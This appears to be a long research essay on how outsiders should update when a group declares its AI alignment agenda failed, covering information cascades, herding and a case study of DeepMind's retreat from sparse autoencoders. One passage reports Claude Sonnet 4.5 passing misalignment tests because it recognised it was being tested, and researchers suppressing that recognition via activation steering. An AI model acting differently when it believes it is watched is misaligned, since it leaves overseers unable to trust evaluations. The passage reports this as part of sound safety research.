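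Finally, the 1.3 is a comparison of the agenda with its own past, but a researcher needs to compare the agenda with the alternatives. Suppose three equally valuable agendas each start with a 30% chance of success and 20 researchers, and the 16 who leave one of them split evenly between the other two. An extra researcher on either of those two is now worth 0.30 / 28, or about 0.011 of V, so an extra researcher is worth nearly twice as much on the abandoned agenda.

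### A student, a rival group and a funder

A doctoral student choosing a topic usually has little evidence of their own, so they should mostly defer on the chance of success and start from something like 8%. The field might gain more from a student on the neglected agenda, but the student bears most of the risk, so whether to take up the topic is a separate question. They need a supervisor who can use the old tools and a thesis that would be worth something even if the approach failed, perhaps one that explains the failure.

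A commenter under *Dangers of deference* suggested that people who explore new ground should defer about what is worth investigating, but not about what is true. The student would then treat the verdict as a reason to look closely at whatever convinced the group. Suppose the student spends three months repeating the group's most discouraging experiment with one obvious flaw removed, and that the result would be encouraging 60% of the time if the agenda is workable and 10% of the time if it's a dead end. There is then about a 14% chance of an encouraging result, which would raise the student's estimate that the agenda is workable from 8% to about 34%. Otherwise the estimate would fall to about 4%, and the student could choose something else, having lost three months.

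A rival group already working on the same kind of agenda has its own evidence, so it shouldn't simply adopt the verdict. Suppose its work had made it 60% confident in its version of the agenda. If the verdict has a likelihood ratio of 5 against the agenda, applies fully to the group's version and rests on evidence the group hasn't already counted, its confidence should fall to about 23%. If the group thinks there is an even chance that its version is unrelated to the one that failed, its confidence should fall to about 42%, halfway between 23% and 60%.

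The rival is also the outsider best placed to benefit when others leave. It has working tools, and it can hire some of the departing researchers and ask them what went wrong. If the number of people on the agenda falls from 20 to 4, each of the rival's researchers is worth about three and a half times as much as before, by the same formula. But the rival has its own sunk costs, and it gains from believing that its competitor's failure was specific to that competitor. It should ask somebody with no stake in the agenda to judge how different the two versions are.

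A funder can reduce support for the agenda without dropping it. If returns are logarithmic, the best way to divide researchers among equally valuable agendas is in proportion to their chances of success. With three agendas and 60 researchers, the agenda whose chance fell to 8% should keep about seven people, and the other two should have 26 or 27 each. Keeping all 20 of its researchers would ignore the verdict, but cutting to four would go too far.

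Funders can also limit the loss of skills by paying two of the departing researchers for a few months to document the code, the data and the failed experiments. This would cost little compared with the original research and would make a later attempt much cheaper. It would also give the funder a better account of the failure than most groups publish.

Funders should compare plans before they act, because several may separately decide that the agenda has become neglected. If they do, and all 16 researchers return to it, an extra researcher will be worth only about a quarter as much as before the verdict.

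## When following becomes herding

Outsiders can each respond sensibly to a verdict and still do badly collectively, because they also watch one another. Suppose a group says its agenda has failed. A funder reads the announcement and cuts its grants for similar work, and two other groups notice and move their staff to other work. A student choosing a thesis topic now sees four organisations pulling back, and may take this as four separate judgements of the agenda when only the first group may have assessed it.

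Herding means following other people's choices in a way that discards one's own evidence or counts one piece of evidence several times. Groups can agree without herding. If four groups had each tested the approach and found that it fails, they would all have left too, and the student would be right to be impressed. Deference isn't always herding either, because a newcomer with no evidence of their own has nothing to discard. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a review of the research, says that economists use "herding" in several senses, and that what Abhijit Banerjee meant by it in 1992 is essentially what others call an information cascade.

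### How a cascade starts

In an information cascade, people rationally copy earlier choices, so their own evidence stops reaching others. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, give the example of a paper submitted to one journal after another. A referee who learns that another journal has rejected the paper should lean a little towards rejection, since the earlier referee may have spotted a real flaw. After two rejections, the next referee should lean further. Eventually a referee may reject the paper whatever they think of it.

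In their basic model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each has some private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not why. Suppose four funders, Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, decide in that order whether to back an agenda. The agenda is as likely to be good as bad, and each funder's evidence is right two times in three.

Ana has only her own evidence, so she follows it, and Ben can tell from her choice what it was. If his evidence agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two cancel out and he is undecided. We assume that undecided people follow their own evidence.

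Now suppose that Ana and Ben have both backed the agenda. Their choices make the odds 4 to 1 in its favour. If Carla's evidence is bad, it halves the odds to 2 to 1, so she backs the agenda anyway. Dev realises that she would have backed it with either kind of evidence, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as Carla was, so he backs it too, as does everyone after him.

A cascade starts as soon as one side leads by two. In each pair of funders, both are right in four cases out of nine, both are wrong in one, and they split in the other four. A split puts the next pair back where Ana and Ben began, so only pairs that agree start a cascade, and one in five of those cascades is wrong. Bikhchandani and colleagues have undecided people toss a coin instead, which raises the share of wrong cascades to two in seven.

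On average, a cascade begins after fewer than four people have chosen, and later choices add no information. If 21 funders wrote down their private evidence and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than 6% of the time. When the same funders choose in turn with the same evidence, they are wrong about 20% of the time. Following is sensible for each funder, but those further back would learn more if earlier funders acted on their own evidence instead.

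A long queue of funders is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks. From the choices alone, an observer should be 80% confident that the funders are right, whether five of them have backed the agenda or five hundred. This also makes cascades fragile, and Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that a little new information can reverse everybody's choice. If Dev had run an experiment whose result was nine times more likely for a bad agenda than for a good one, he would have declined, and everyone behind him would have learnt something from his choice. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) explains that wrong cascades don't form if private evidence can be arbitrarily strong, since somebody will eventually have enough to go against the earlier choices. It also points out that people who irrationally trust only their own evidence help those behind them, because their choices reveal that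 evidence.

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory by drawing from one of two urns without telling participants which. Participants took turns seeing a draw privately and then predicting the urn publicly, and they earned money if they were right. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the earlier predictions made copying rational. The experiment shows that people can reason this way when the problem is simple enough. Unlike the participants, researchers deciding whether to leave an agenda don't know how reliable their colleagues' evidence is, but they can ask for reasons.

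Asking for reasons helps prevent a cascade. If the funders could see one another's evidence as well as their choices, a long enough run of bad evidence would eventually change their minds, even after a promising start. A cascade can form only if people see others leave an agenda without seeing the evidence behind the decision, so a group makes one more likely when it leaves quietly or gives only its conclusion.

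### One verdict counted four times

In the running example, a verdict multiplies the odds against the agenda by 5, which lowers an outsider's estimate from 30% to 8%. Suppose three more groups then leave the agenda. An outsider who treats all four exits as independent verdicts multiplies the odds against it by 5 four times, or 625 in total, and ends at about 0.07%. If the three groups left only because the first one did, their exits add no evidence, and the estimate should stay at 8%.

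Even 8% may be too low, because the groups that followed may have had evidence in the agenda's favor. Suppose each of the three would carry on only if it gave the agenda at least a 20% chance, and each has private evidence that is twice as likely if the agenda works as if it doesn't. Before the verdict, each would have put the chance at 46% and carried on. A group with equally strong evidence against the agenda would have put it at 18% and left, so outsiders could have inferred which kind of evidence a group had from whether it stayed.

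After the verdict, a group with good news gives the agenda a 15% chance, and a group with bad news gives it 4%. Both leave, so their exits don't show which news they had. If the three groups had combined their good news with the verdict, they would have given the agenda a 41% chance and stayed. An outsider who counted the four exits gives it 0.07%.

A verdict can therefore start a cascade by itself, without a lead of two, if it outweighs what the other groups know. Whether a cascade starts also depends on how high a chance of success those groups require. If they had needed only a 10% chance to carry on, all three would have stayed, and outsiders could have inferred that each had seen something encouraging.

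Exits usually fall between copying and independent judgement. Suppose a group that has heard the verdict leaves 80% of the time if the agenda is a dead end and 70% of the time if it could work. Three such exits multiply the odds that the agenda is a dead end by only about 1.5, which lowers the outsider's estimate that it could work from 8% to about 5%.

Double counting can happen even when only one group has abandoned its agenda. An outsider may read the group's verdict, hear from a colleague that the agenda is dead, and then find that a funder has lost interest in it. If the colleague and the funder both got their opinion from the verdict, the outsider has only one piece of evidence. This is easy to avoid when people say where their opinions came from, as Tsvi recommends.

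The same problem occurs in published science, where it is easier to measure. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) describes work on claims about how drugs affect genes. The researchers treated everyone who had published on a claim as its community. Claims from centralised communities were much less likely to replicate because their experiments were not independent, so a claim could have much less evidence behind it than readers would expect from the number of papers. These were positive claims. Nobody has to run an experiment to abandon an agenda, so decisions to abandon one may well depend on one another even more.

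### Reputation and shared funders

People may also copy others to protect their careers. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) describes managers who sometimes imitate other managers' investments and ignore substantial private information because they care about how the labour market judges them. This is rational for the manager but bad for society.

Their model assumes that good judges tend to see the same thing, because they all see part of the same truth, while poor judges see noise. Suppose half of all researchers are good judges who always reach the same conclusion about an agenda, and the other half judge at random. A funder watches two researchers and doesn't yet know whether the agenda is sound. Two good judges always agree, and any other pair agrees half the time. If the later researcher agrees with the earlier one, the funder should raise the probability that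 the later researcher is a good judge from 50% to 60%. If they disagree, the funder should lower it to 33%. A researcher who privately doubts an earlier verdict therefore has a good reason to keep quiet.

Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, describes the other attraction as sharing the blame. If everyone drops an agenda that later turns out to have been sound, nobody looks especially foolish, but someone who stays alone on a dead end does. Scharfstein and Stein's model assumed that good judges' evidence is more alike than other people's. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that, except in degenerate cases, managers in the model may herd even without this assumption. Reputational herding may therefore be possible in more settings than the original argument implied.

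Rewarding people directly for agreeing has a similar effect. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the laboratory experiments and added a version that rewarded conformity, modelled on proceedings where people have an incentive to make their reports match. They saw substantial cascades in that version too.

An outsider should probably take less notice when a little-known researcher joins an exodus than when a famous one does. The model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* predicts that people with a high reputation herd less, because they trust their own evidence more and can survive a bad outcome. Earlier research predicted a different effect of reputation, so the model is only a mild reason to discount the exits of little-known researchers.

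Reputational pressure can also lead people to act against their beliefs. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) models scientists who can see one another's evidence but also want to act like their colleagues. A large part of the community may end up with accurate beliefs and still choose the worse option. An outsider who infers beliefs from behaviour will then be wrong about much of the field. A 2023 version of *Conformity in Scientific Networks* also reports that conforming sometimes improves results, roughly because copying several people who have independent data is an easy way to pool it. Copying the first few people to leave an agenda works if they left on their own evidence, but copying those who leave later works steadily less well.

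Dependence on a few funders can produce the same pattern without any group copying another. In 2020, one foundation supplied more than 60% of the money MIRI had received or been awarded by the time of its verdict. Suppose five smaller groups work on related agendas and depend on a single funder. One programme officer there finds a sixth group's verdict on its own agenda convincing and declines to renew any of the five grants. The five groups might have disagreed with the verdict or never read it. The public sees six groups stop, but the only evidence is one verdict and one person's reading of it.

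A funder may discourage an agenda without rejecting any applications. A group that expects a sceptical reader will leave the unfashionable agenda out of its application, and the grant officer may conclude from the shortage of applications that researchers have lost interest. Conjecture spent months making its research easier for funders to understand, so groups do change their work to suit funders. A funder that wants to know what its grantees think could ask them what they would work on if their funding were guaranteed whatever they answered.

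### Why a field should not all make the same choice

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a community does better when its members divide their labour among different approaches, even if they all agree about which one is best. If he is right, herding can be a problem even when everyone joins the most promising approach.

Suppose twenty researchers can work on either of two approaches. The better approach has a 50% chance of success with ten people, and adding more doesn't raise it. The weaker one gains three percentage points per researcher, up to 30% with ten. If everyone joins the better approach, the field has a 50% chance of solving the problem. If they split evenly, it has a 65% chance, assuming the two approaches succeed or fail independently.

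Kitcher also thought ambition could help bring about the split. If the people on a successful approach share the credit equally, each of twenty people on the better approach can expect 2.5% of the credit, while someone working alone on the weaker approach can expect 3%. In this example, four people would move, and the field's chance of success would rise to 56%. The wish for credit would therefore bring about part of the split. But if funders think less of anyone who sticks with a failed agenda, as in Scharfstein and Stein's model, the four may not move.

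Diversity is also hard to keep when everybody hears the same news. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman imagines four medical researchers who give a new treatment a 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% chance of being better than the old one. Each tests the treatment they think is better, so only two test the new one. The new treatment is better, but both researchers testing it get unlucky results, each one and a half times as likely if the treatment were worse. The chance that both are unlucky is 16%.

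The four then share their results, and their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Everyone goes back to the old treatment, and because work on it gives no information about the new one, nobody discovers the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, her estimate would have been 56%, and she would have run another experiment, which might have corrected the mistake.

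Zollman then simulated larger groups, with random starting beliefs and many rounds of experiments. Researchers in a ring, who saw only their two neighbours' results, settled on the better option more often than researchers who saw everybody's, but took much longer. When everyone sees every result, a run of unlucky ones affects the whole community at once. He found the same trade-off between speed and reliability when he tested every possible network of three to six people.

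Publishing the evidence is the remedy for a cascade, but Zollman's model shows that it can also make a community drop a good option too early. Nobody in the model is herding, since they all share real data and reason correctly about it. But only the people working on an option learn anything about it, so once a verdict has led everyone to leave an agenda, it will produce no more results, good or bad. Treating the lack of results five years later as further evidence against the agenda would count those departures twice.

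The effect is less general than Zollman first claimed. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reruns his simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman had set the better option to succeed 50.1% of the time and the other 50%. With ten researchers, the ring's advantage over the fully connected group shrank to less than two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. With Zollman's original success rates but a hundred researchers, the fully connected group was right 99% of the time after about 20 rounds. The ring was always right, but took 1,977 rounds on average.

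Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that limiting communication helps only when there are few researchers, they collect little data at a time, and the options are nearly equal. Otherwise it just slows everyone down. They doubted that anyone could say which real communities meet these conditions, because the models leave so much out.

Alignment research may be one of the fields more prone to this effect. ARC has five full-time researchers, groups publish few clear-cut results, and experienced people disagree about which agendas are promising. These are reasons to take the effect seriously. But nobody has measured whether alignment agendas are nearly equal in the relevant sense, and a simulated slot machine is very different from a research programme.

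Researchers can avoid herding without keeping results secret. Rosenstock and colleagues thought it would be odd for a community short of data to share less of it, and suggested that a few stubborn or exploratory researchers would also prevent the problem. So would a rule about how much evidence people need before they reject a theory. In a related model, in which researchers often try the option they think is worse, full communication did better than the ring. So a funder should circulate the verdict and all the data behind it, and pay a few people to carry on. Their work is worth more than its chance of success suggests, because it is also the only way to discover that the verdict was wrong. That reason still holds when too many people work on the agenda for it to count as neglected.

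Convincing historical examples are harder to find than simulated ones. Philosophers have often cited the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist, Eddy Palmer, reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but his method couldn't detect the kind that causes ulcers. On the usual account, his study led the field to abandon a correct theory until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered the bacterium responsible, for which they won a Nobel Prize.

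Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language medical literature of the decade before Palmer's paper and concluded that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial theory. Earlier claims about bacteria had failed to replicate, and treatments that reduced stomach acid seemed to work. They argue that it may be difficult to find another case in which too much communication did this kind of harm. Their result suggests that when a verdict seems to have driven researchers away from an agenda, it is worth checking how many had left before the announcement.

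Newer simulations point to a related danger in copying whatever seems to be succeeding. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) ran 2,301 simulations of scientists who do experiments, build theories in the form of small neural networks, and borrow parts of one another's theories. The simulated scientists can judge a theory only by how well it fits the data they have collected, but Louis and Dubova can also check it against the simulated world.

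The simulated scientists consistently overrated their own theories, more so when the world was complicated. When they preferred to borrow from colleagues whose theories looked best, they discarded poor theories efficiently but explored fewer possibilities and missed better ones. When Louis and Dubova tuned the scientists' social habits to make their theories look as successful as possible, the theories became worse. The simulation concerns joining apparent winners, while a verdict of failure concerns leaving an apparent loser. But people who leave an agenda must choose another, and if they all choose whatever looks most promising that year, the field's confidence in it may rise faster than its quality. Like Zollman's, this result shows what could happen but gives no estimate of how often it happens in real laboratories.

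### Telling a herd from shared evidence

When several groups leave an agenda, the most useful number is how many of them tested it. If two of four groups ran their own experiments, and each group's verdict deserves the full likelihood ratio of 5, an outsider who began with 30% confidence in the agenda should drop to about 2%. This calculation assumes the tests were independent. If the groups shared code, data or advisers, one flaw could explain both results. Redwood's two attempts at adversarial training came from one team, so they were less convincing than failures by two groups with different methods would have been.

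A group's stated reasons can help show whether it is following others. A group that has judged the agenda for itself can usually describe something it saw, and the details will differ from other groups' details. A group that is following will tend to cite the verdict or say that the field has moved on. But people can also give the same reason because they have the same good evidence. For example, Dalrymple at ARIA and Mehta at Coordinal both concluded that leading AI companies would do much of their planned work anyway. Neither seems to have copied the other, but both were reacting to the same rapid progress, so their exits are stronger evidence than one exit would be, but weaker than two independent ones.

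Timing helps to separate these cases. Groups that leave within a month of a verdict have probably not had time to run a test, though they may already have been close to leaving. A group that left a year earlier can't have been copying the verdict, but its exit may have influenced the verdict, in which case outsiders should hesitate to count both as full evidence. If many groups leave at once without a verdict, they may all be responding to a public event, such as the release of a much better model, and outsiders can examine that event themselves.

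Outsiders can also ask people what they would have concluded on their own. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, report an experiment that asked participants for their beliefs as well as their choices, because choices alone can't show whether somebody has stopped using their own evidence. In the earlier example, three groups left an agenda after a verdict, although each had favorable evidence about the agenda. If asked, each would have said that its own evidence gave the agenda a 46% chance. A funder who heard this from all three, and knew that they had started at 30% and had separate evidence, could work out that the right estimate was 41%, not 8%.

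People asked afterward what they used to believe may not answer accurately, because it is hard to remember an opinion after changing it and few people like to admit they followed a crowd. A funder could avoid this by asking every grantee each year for a private estimate of its agenda's chances of success, and keeping the answers. When one group announces that its agenda has failed, the funder would already know what the other groups believed before they heard the news.

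## A test case: Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it would put less work into sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the tool it had spent most of the previous year studying. Outsiders can check this verdict much more thoroughly than MIRI's because the team published its experiments, other researchers had already tested SAEs, and people argued about the conclusion in public.

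### The hopes for sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour and how. A language model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers, called activations. Most of these numbers respond to several unrelated things, so researchers can't simply read one concept from each. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. On this view, a model has many more concepts than numbers to store them in, so it stores each concept as a direction, meaning a pattern spread over many numbers. The patterns overlap, but this does little harm because only a few concepts matter at any moment.

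An SAE is a small additional network that should undo the mixing. It approximates each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction the SAE has learnt, called a feature, and each z is the strength with which that feature is present. Most of the z's are zero. Training pushes down the sum of two things:

(error in reconstructing x)² + λ × (total strength of the active features)

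Here λ sets the penalty for using more features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes typical dictionaries as having 16 to 64 times as many features as the activation has numbers. Training doesn't specify which concepts an SAE should find. People or other language models label the features afterwards, based on the texts that activate them.

Teams at Conjecture and Anthropic introduced SAEs for language models in 2023. Anthropic later amplified a single feature in one of its Claude models, which made the model talk constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the interpretability researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso attributes much of the excitement to the charisma of Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, and to the many young researchers Nanda was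 mentoring. Nanda has described the early hopes as very ambitious, with SAEs finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for, representing each one crisply, and ideally listing them all.

### The team's experiment

Nobody knows which concepts a language model really uses, so an SAE's dictionary can't be checked against them. The team therefore tested whether SAEs did better than a well-implemented simpler method on a task people already cared about. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), who published the verdict on the AI Alignment Forum, chose the task of detecting requests for help in causing harm. They wanted a detector that would still work on kinds of request that weren't in its training data. They expected SAEs to have an advantage because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental quirks of the training examples.

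The simpler method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the request as harmful if the total is high enough. The team used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 from different datasets for the final test. The test examples included harmful requests disguised in ways absent from the training data, and harmless requests that looked dangerous. The model was the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google.

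The team scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar requests and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Detectors that used a single SAE feature did worse. The team suspected its SAEs had been trained on too little real conversation, so it trained them further on chats, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Detectors with five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar requests but transferred less well to unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

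Part of the trouble was that the SAEs lost information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves, performance fell by only 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. Training the SAEs further on chats reduced the drop on unfamiliar data to 0.039.

SAEs did help the team find a mistake in its own data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless collection contained questions, while the harmful one contained only instructions. The researchers removed this and similar differences before the final comparison. Removing them was slightly unfair to SAEs, since the linear probe might otherwise have learnt the same quirks and done worse. The researchers doubted they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone,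 unless they had read through the data.

### What the verdict covered

DeepMind's verdict contained evidence, a judgement, a staffing decision and advice to others, whereas MIRI's 2020 verdict had left out only the advice. The DeepMind team judged that SAEs and close relatives such as transcoders were unlikely to change the field dramatically any time soon, and plausibly never would. It decided to turn, at least for a while, to other projects, such as studying models deliberately trained to deceive. It also speculated that the field had somewhat overinvested in SAEs.

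Smith and colleagues said they were not committing to giving up on SAEs, and weren't claiming that SAEs were useless or that no one should work on them. They thought it was very hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones. They wanted other researchers to spend less time improving the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active features, and more time studying why SAEs fail at practical tasks. In their view, a good project would find the cause of a known fault, fix it and check that the fix had worked. They could imagine returning to SAEs if somebody made progress on the main problems.

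### Whether the experiment tested the right thing

Sam Marks, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, thought the experiment had little to do with the main claims for SAEs. Even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly and completely into concepts that people understand, he would not expect a detector that used a few of those concepts to do much better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe. He thought the team had tested a more general idea, that classifiers generalise better if they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, and that this idea could be false however good the SAE was.

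The team partly agreed, and after seeing the results its members were much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on this task. In the terms of the running example, Marks was arguing for a likelihood ratio close to 1. If SAEs would lose such a comparison 80% of the time as a dead end and 60% of the time as a sound idea, an outsider who had given them a 30% chance of being sound should lower it only to 24%.

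Nanda replied that this experiment alone hadn't changed his mind. Several other attempts to use SAEs for practical tasks had failed, researchers kept finding faults in the features, and the few successes seemed niche or contrived. He thought uses would be easier to find if SAEs were as good as people had hoped. He also considered harmful intent a fair test because people want to detect it, and he would have been satisfied with an SAE detector that came close. He said his team disagreed about how much to conclude from the experiment.

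Nanda's argument is stronger than any single result, but it assumes that people had been looking hard for uses. A month before the verdict, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, could name only three papers in which SAEs had helped with a realistic task and two in which they had failed. Hardly anyone had compared SAEs with good alternatives. So the small number of successes by March 2025 was weaker evidence than it seemed, although the evidence has become stronger since.

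Marks accepted most of Nanda's evidence but thought some of it weakened the case for interpretability as a whole, such as SAEs losing at a task to a simple method that doesn't involve interpretability. He counted linear probes as such a method when people use them only as classifiers. Faults in the features are evidence against SAEs in particular, at least for people who had expected SAEs to be accurate and complete. Marks had never expected that and had treated them as a fancy way of sorting activations into groups, so he could agree with much of the verdict and have little reason to change his plans.

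### How many independent tests there were

Smith and colleagues cited three other negative papers. In one, Kantamneni and colleagues trained detectors for 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They tested whether an imaginary practitioner choosing among five ordinary methods would do better with SAE detectors added to the options. Under normal conditions, the practitioner picked an SAE detector for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than without them. SAEs also gave no consistent advantage when data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabeled, and they often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. The researchers also found that simple methods could expose faulty datasets about as well as SAEs, which weakens the one positive result in DeepMind's experiment.

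Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge from a model by setting the relevant features to negative values whenever they became active. This partly worked, but its side effects were similar to or larger than those of an existing method that retrains part of the model. The SAE method did more damage to the model's answers on unrelated subjects, but seemed to do less to its predictions of ordinary text.

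*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering a model, which means making it include a chosen concept in its writing. The tests used 500 concepts at each of four places inside two Gemma models, and a language model judged the results. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by retraining the model. SAEs weren't competitive at steering or at detecting whether a text contained the concept.

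These look like four separate failures, but they overlap.

| Test | Authors who also signed the verdict | SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, harmful requests | All | DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, some with further training on chats |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, 113 classification tasks | Nanda and Rajamanoharan | Gemma Scope, with the main results repeated on another group's SAEs for a Llama model |
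| Farrell and colleagues, removing knowledge | Conmy | Gemma Scope, and some they trained themselves |
| Wu and colleagues, steering and detection | None | Gemma Scope |

Two of the three parallel papers share authors with the verdict, and all of the tests used DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs. The shared authors are the smaller problem. They had built these SAEs and would have liked them to succeed, so they had little reason to choose tasks on which SAEs would lose. But a flaw in Gemma Scope could have spoiled all four results. The experiments on Llama and on the SAEs that Farrell's team trained make this less likely, though they don't rule it out.

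Smith and colleagues also mentioned two outside results. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse, using each feature's highest value anywhere in a prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues later matched that kind of advantage with a better conventional probe.

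Suppose each of the four failures in the table is twice as likely if SAEs will never be a big step forward as if they will. An outsider who starts with a 30% chance that they will, and counts the four failures as independent, ends at about 3%. If the failures overlap so much that they count as only two independent ones, the estimate should be about 10%. Someone who sides with Marks, and uses a ratio of only 1.33 instead of two, ends at about 12% counting four failures and 19% counting two. So an outsider should have become considerably more doubtful, but the published evidence didn't justify near-certainty. The three parallel papers came out between October 2024 and February 2025, so anyone who read them at the time had already made most of this adjustment before the verdict.

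### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

On 1 December 2025, Nanda (2025) gave a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, about two essays he had posted the day before. His team had now given up a much larger ambition than SAEs, which was to understand a neural network almost completely.

He said he had learnt little from the first half of 2024, when the team was trying to make SAEs reconstruct activations better without knowing what a better score was good for. The work became more productive when the team asked what people could do with SAEs. SAEs were "pretty great" when researchers didn't know what was happening inside a model and wanted ideas, but simpler tools worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

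Nanda's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored perfectly on tests for misaligned behaviour because it could tell it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's activations for a prompt about being in a test and a prompt about talking to a real user, subtracted one from the other, and removed the difference from the model's activations during the tests. This made the model less inclined to believe it was being tested, which made the tests useful again. He pointed out that years of work on near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to this.

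He now recommends starting from a goal that would matter for the safety of very advanced AI, then choosing a measurable task on today's models as a proxy for that goal. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but his team aims to check after about two weeks whether they have found anything that helps with such a task. The team encouraged interpretability researchers elsewhere to work the same way. It didn't ask everyone to stop trying to reverse-engineer networks, and said it was hard to tell whether too many people were doing so.

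The December account contained little new evidence about SAEs. It rested largely on the experiments behind the March verdict, so an outsider who treated the two announcements as separate evidence would count those experiments twice. The Claude example was new, but it showed that a simple method had succeeded at one task where the researchers knew which concept they wanted. That is weak evidence about whether a much fuller understanding of neural networks would be worth having in ten years.

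### Replies to the team

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argued that researchers should keep aiming for a full understanding of neural networks, because the most dangerous AI systems may look very different from today's and a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. He thought researchers could measure progress towards this goal and had made a lot, for instance by training small models in which a few parts account for each behaviour. OpenAI and DeepMind were therefore making different bets, the kind of division of labour Kitcher favoured.

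A broader criticism was that important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for how they will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would change, let alone within ten years. One reply was that most progress comes from small improvements, and that people who expect those to reduce the risk from AI should pursue them. Experiments on SAEs could not settle this disagreement, because it is about how science works.

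*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position between Nanda's and Gao's. Researchers would train AI assistants to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, instead of studying networks by hand. One part of the assistant compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and another part answers people's questions using only that list. The list is valuable because people can inspect it, whether or not it matches the model's true concepts. So a central idea of SAEs can still be useful even if the more ambitious hopes for them were wrong.

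In 2026 a critic worried that the pragmatic approach combined the disadvantages of two kinds of research. Looking inside a model takes extra work, but under Nanda's rules the results must compete with methods that skip that work. Projects would then, in the critic's view, survive for beating a simple method rather than for teaching anyone anything. But Nanda allows projects that aim at understanding, and would judge them by whether they make correct predictions, so the criticism applies mainly to teams that follow his advice carelessly.

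Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, went much further than the team. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he listed the SAE verdict among a series of disappointments going back to 2015 and concluded that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent". He recommended spending less on mechanistic interpretability and assuming it would not work out. Hendrycks had criticised the field for years and promoted an alternative he had helped develop, which studies patterns across many neurons instead of tracing individual mechanisms.

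Hendrycks was generalising from one tool to a field, but the step had some basis, since Marks had also said that some of these results should lower people's opinion of interpretability as a whole. Still, the results don't support Hendrycks's conclusion very well. Linear probes and the steering method used on Claude both work on a network's internal activations, so their success is evidence that some information inside networks is easy to find and use.

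Christopher Potts is a more surprising defender of the field, because he co-wrote *AxBench*, which produced some of the best evidence against SAEs. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) recommended judging interpretability claim by claim instead of dismissing whole areas, because he had seen unfashionable subjects, including neural networks, become central to AI. He wanted the wider field to grow, though he admitted that he couldn't yet point to a clear case in which interpretability had made AI safer.

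### Research on SAEs after the verdict

Researchers continued to work on SAEs, publishing at least eight papers on them or close relatives between July and October 2026. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* examines the effects of features later in the network, and *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a new variant. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) sets out to diagnose and repair a cause of unreliable features, the kind of project DeepMind's team had recommended. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) and *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) return to removing knowledge, the task at which Farrell and colleagues had failed. This count can't show whether the field has shrunk, because it leaves out researchers who moved to other subjects.

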